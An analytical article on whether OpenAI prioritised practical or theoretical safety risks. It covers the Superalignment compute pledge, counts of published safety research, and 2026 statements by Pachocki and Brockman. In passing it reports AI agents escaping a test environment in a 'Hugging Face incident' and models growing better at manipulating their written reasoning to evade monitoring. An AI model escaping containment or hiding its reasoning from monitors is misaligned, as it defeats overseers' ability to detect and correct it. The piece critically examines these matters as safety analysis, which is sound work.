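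On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had still not disclosed the specific violations. METR declined to comment to NPR. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or used one as a pretext.

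This dispute also differed from the one French-Owen had started. None of the three says that OpenAI fired them for trying to publish a paper, and they did not argue for publishing everything. Korbak and Balesni were sharing information privately with people outside the company, which can let experts check a lab's work without giving it to every competitor. This only works if employees know what they may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of close access for outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Until OpenAI explains which conduct broke its rules, a cautious employee has good reason to share less with outsiders than those rules allow.

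## What the account shows about OpenAI's priorities

Some readers took French-Owen's paragraph as evidence that OpenAI neglects the dangers that worry them most. He didn't write that. To get there from what he did write, a reader has to accept five claims:

1. French-Owen saw more work on practical risks than on theoretical ones.
2. What he saw was typical of the whole company.
3. The amount of work on a risk shows how much priority OpenAI gives it.
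4. OpenAI therefore gave theoretical risks low priority.
5. That was a mistake.

Whatever French-Owen's motives for writing, there is little reason to doubt that the safety work he saw dealt mostly with practical risks. His claim that this is true of the whole company needs more support than one engineer could give it.

### How typical his view was

French-Owen's job would have put him in contact with practical safety staff more often than with researchers studying long-term risks. OpenAI advertised for a software engineer to "work with our entire engineering team" on systems that detect and prevent abuse.

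A product engineer's impression of OpenAI's safety work could depend on which safety staff he met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 280 people working on safety, 180 of them (about 64%) on practical risks and 100 on theoretical ones. If he came across half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, he would meet 90 people working on practical risks and 10 on theoretical ones. He could then honestly report that 90% of the safety work he saw was practical.

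To correct for this, divide the ratio he observed by how many times more readily he meets practical staff. Here that is 9 divided by 5, or 1.8 practical workers for each theoretical one. The same observation fits very different companies (all figures invented):

| How readily he meets practical staff, compared with theoretical staff | True split behind an observed 90:10 |
|---|---|
| Equally | 90:10 |
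| Twice as readily | 82:18 |
| Five times | 64:36 |
| Nine times | 50:50 |
| Twenty times | 31:69 |

French-Owen wrote that there was "more focus" on practical risks but gave no ratio. If about 70% of the safety staff he met worked on practical risks and 30% on theoretical ones, the theoretical group could still have been a small majority if he was two and a half times as likely to meet someone from the practical group.

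Leo Gao's comment that OpenAI doesn't have much x-risk work is better evidence than French-Owen's account, because Gao's position would bias him the other way. As an alignment researcher who works on existential risk, he should meet more of the people studying theoretical risks than a product engineer like French-Owen does, and he still thought there were few of them. The two men agreed even though each was likely to overlook the kind of work the other saw. Practical risks therefore probably did get the larger share of OpenAI's safety work, though neither man's account shows how much larger.

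### Staff, computing power and authority

A company can prioritize a risk by assigning people to it, giving those people computing power, or letting them stop a release. Practical safety work needs many people, partly because OpenAI has many users. Staff have to write rules for each kind of abuse, investigate suspicious accounts, and fix filters that block legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Research on controlling future models may need only a few dozen people, but they have to train and test large models repeatedly, which takes a lot of computing power. A small team that can stop a launch may also have more influence than a much larger team that can only advise.

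The Superalignment team's headcount made superintelligence look like a much smaller concern at OpenAI than the company's pledge of computing power did. When OpenAI created the team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. About 25 people, roughly one employee in forty, remained on the team when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never kept the pledge, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never came close to getting 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned, so the team may have lost out because it lost its most powerful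 ally. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start; if so, it never had the priority that OpenAI had announced.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. Because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, for example, the pledged 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

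In a later letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. When it announced the commitment, OpenAI did expect many teams to help, but specifically with aligning superintelligence. It matters which kind of safety a company means, because under the letter's interpretation, computing power used to catch scammers could count toward a promise about AI that might escape human control.

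Kahn's reporting is the strongest evidence that OpenAI gave theoretical risks low priority, and it is independent of French-Owen, who joined the month the team ended. It may also help explain what he saw, because OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Even if they had all continued their work, a newcomer would have had trouble recognizing it as a single effort.

Practical risks did not always get priority either. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it also stopped testing models for that risk before release, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the summer of 2025, it internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating in the fall, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized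 in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Blocking them would be a real drawback, and there may have been good reasons for the lower rating. Still, French-Owen lists bio-weapons among the practical risks, and the employees worried about them seem to have lost the argument.

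A theoretical risk also shaped one of OpenAI's main products, though this required almost no staff. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote out a chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI hid this text from users. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains why in *An Alien Mind* (2026). If training rewards only the result and ignores the written reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, so researchers can read it for warning signs. Showing the reasoning to customers would presumably have created pressure to train it to look presentable. Pachocki says OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from copying the model, but calls this a secondary reason.

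OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, while French-Owen worked there. An engineer could easily have seen the model's hidden reasoning as a design choice or a trade secret rather than as safety work.

### Counts of published research

Publications offer a view of the labs that doesn't depend on any employee's position within them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They put each paper in the one category that fit it best.

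| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where those are hard to make | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what is happening inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on strange or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce them | 3 |
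| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI in fundamentally safer ways | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behavior to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

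Only three of the 80 papers are about power-seeking, but the count is weak evidence about OpenAI's balance of work. It combines papers from three labs, and Anthropic wrote most of those on interpretability. It also leaves out hate speech and most of French-Owen's other practical risks because they don't meet the study's definition of large-scale. The categories don't separate practical from theoretical work either. For example, human feedback makes today's chatbots less offensive, but some research on it is about how people could supervise systems they no longer fully understand. The count also omits unpublished research, which Delaney and colleagues call a potentially significant limitation.

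None of the 80 papers was mainly about interactions between AI systems or about containing a misaligned one. These two gaps look worse after the Hugging Face incident, when cooperating agents escaped their test environment. The search missed related Google DeepMind work on groups of agents, and more papers might not have prevented the incident, but outsiders had identified both gaps almost two years before it happened.

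Delaney and colleagues also considered how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Work on power-seeking helps little with any of these. Most of the danger comes from future systems, so customers give companies little credit for reducing it now. Much power-seeking is legal, which makes it hard to regulate. And an agent that avoids gaining resources may be worse at its job. A company following these incentives could end up with roughly the emphasis French-Owen saw without anyone deciding that power-seeking was unimportant.

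Two other counts run into 2025, but neither can be used to test his distinction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers, about one in eight, among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort publications by title into safety, capabilities and other. OpenAI's part of that sample is 59 blog posts over about ten years, and a post on hate speech would go into the same category as one on power-seeking. A proper test would need OpenAI's figures for staff and computing power by type of risk, and a record of how often each safety team had delayed a release.

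### Whether the emphasis was a mistake

If OpenAI did put most of its safety effort into practical risks, a good reason is that its product could already hurt people. By September 2026 ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users, twice as many as when French-Owen left, and some 300 million people a week were asking it about health, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Bad advice could harm these users before researchers finish their work on superintelligence.

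Practical work can also teach lessons that apply to more theoretical risks. After the Superalignment team's leaders resigned, Altman and Brockman said they would put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. Pachocki's essay gives this approach some support, since he wrote that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been intertwined with AI progress as a whole. For example, learning from human feedback was key to training early AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor the models' written reasoning. He also expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent told to do something malicious may go further than its operator intended. Monitoring built to detect criminal use could then also help detect misaligned behavior by the model.

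But learning from failures takes time, and the failures have to be survivable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that aviation took 50 years to cut its rate of deaths per distance traveled about a hundredfold, and that AI developers don't have 50 years. Airlines could investigate each crash and improve the next plane, but if an AI system took control away from people, they might not be able to do the same. Some precautions also have to come early, as OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning did. If OpenAI had trained its models to write presentable reasoning and only later realized that it needed honest reasoning, it might not have been able to recover it.

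Mowshowitz and MIRI both made arguments of this kind in early 2025, in critiques of OpenAI's statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. They were not replying to French-Owen, whose essay came later, but his readers would have had this sort of criticism in mind.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* is friendlier to the company than French-Owen's remark might suggest. He thought OpenAI's document was very good given its assumptions, and agreed that releasing models step by step was useful for now. But he objected to the assumptions that AI would remain a "mere tool", that the economy would keep working in recognizable ways, and that progress would bring no sudden jumps. He expected competition to push companies to remove people from decisions once those people no longer added anything. He also doubted that several layers of safeguards would protect against a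 very capable model, because the skills that got it past one layer would mostly get it past the others. He thought a company should learn from releases partly to know when to stop.

MIRI published its response as the view of one author, who thought OpenAI had the burden of proof backwards because a company that believes its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. The response was especially critical of OpenAI's hope that a powerful AI would help solve alignment. An AI able to do that might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are. OpenAI had said in 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

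French-Owen's correction doesn't answer either critique. Both were about whether the methods would keep working as models became more capable, which doesn't depend on how many people at OpenAI worked on safety. Hiring many more people to deal with fraud and self-harm wouldn't resolve that concern.

OpenAI's emphasis on practical risks is easier to defend than its treatment of the Superalignment team. A company with that many users needs a large practical safety staff and has commercial reasons to pay for one. It has much weaker commercial reasons to pay for research on power-seeking, so that research depends on leaders to protect it when chips are scarce. OpenAI publicly promised this protection and, if Kahn's sources are right, failed to provide it within a year.

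### What OpenAI's leaders said in September 2026

Fourteen months after French-Owen called an intelligence explosion theoretical, Pachocki wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. Of OpenAI's three main aims, he called the one that covers this transition "by far the most urgent". He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted binding safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

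His account of OpenAI's alignment research partly explains the urgency. One common method rewards a model for behaving well during training, but that behavior may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that should have followed from the same values. Another method builds on examples of good character in the text a model learns from. If later training then pushes the model hard toward difficult goals, it can learn to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to fit those goals.

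Reading a model's reasoning was also becoming less reliable as a check. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki thought researchers might overcome these problems, but expected the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

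OpenAI was also working toward the intelligence explosion that Pachocki warned about. He wrote that the company directs its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same holiday weekend as Pachocki's essay, the company published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its research. An intelligence explosion had become a priority for OpenAI both as a danger and as a research goal, so an employee who saw a lot of work on it in 2026 could not assume that the work was for safety.

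Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". The one firm number he gave was that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, where they used GPT-6 Astra to find and fix weaknesses. This is practical work by French-Owen's definition, though keeping intruders out of a system may also make it harder for a model to escape. Brockman also said that a lot of the computing power behind Astra went into safety and alignment, but he didn't give the share, which outsiders have reason to want after the 2023 pledge. When the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not secured its systems before the Hugging Face incident, Brockman said that earlier models would have made much less progress, and acknowledged that defenders had lost time.

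These statements are weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities in July 2025, because they came after an incident that made theoretical risks much harder to put off. Some of its leaders were already concerned before the incident. Pachocki recalled spending a night in mid-2023 with a colleague, wondering how to alert people that machines smarter than them were coming. But by spring 2024, OpenAI was turning down the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

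Competition may partly explain why concern did not turn into resources. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic the same week, was less forgiving and wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly." A lab that fears falling behind may sincerely rank loss of control as its greatest danger and still use any additional computing power to build its next model.
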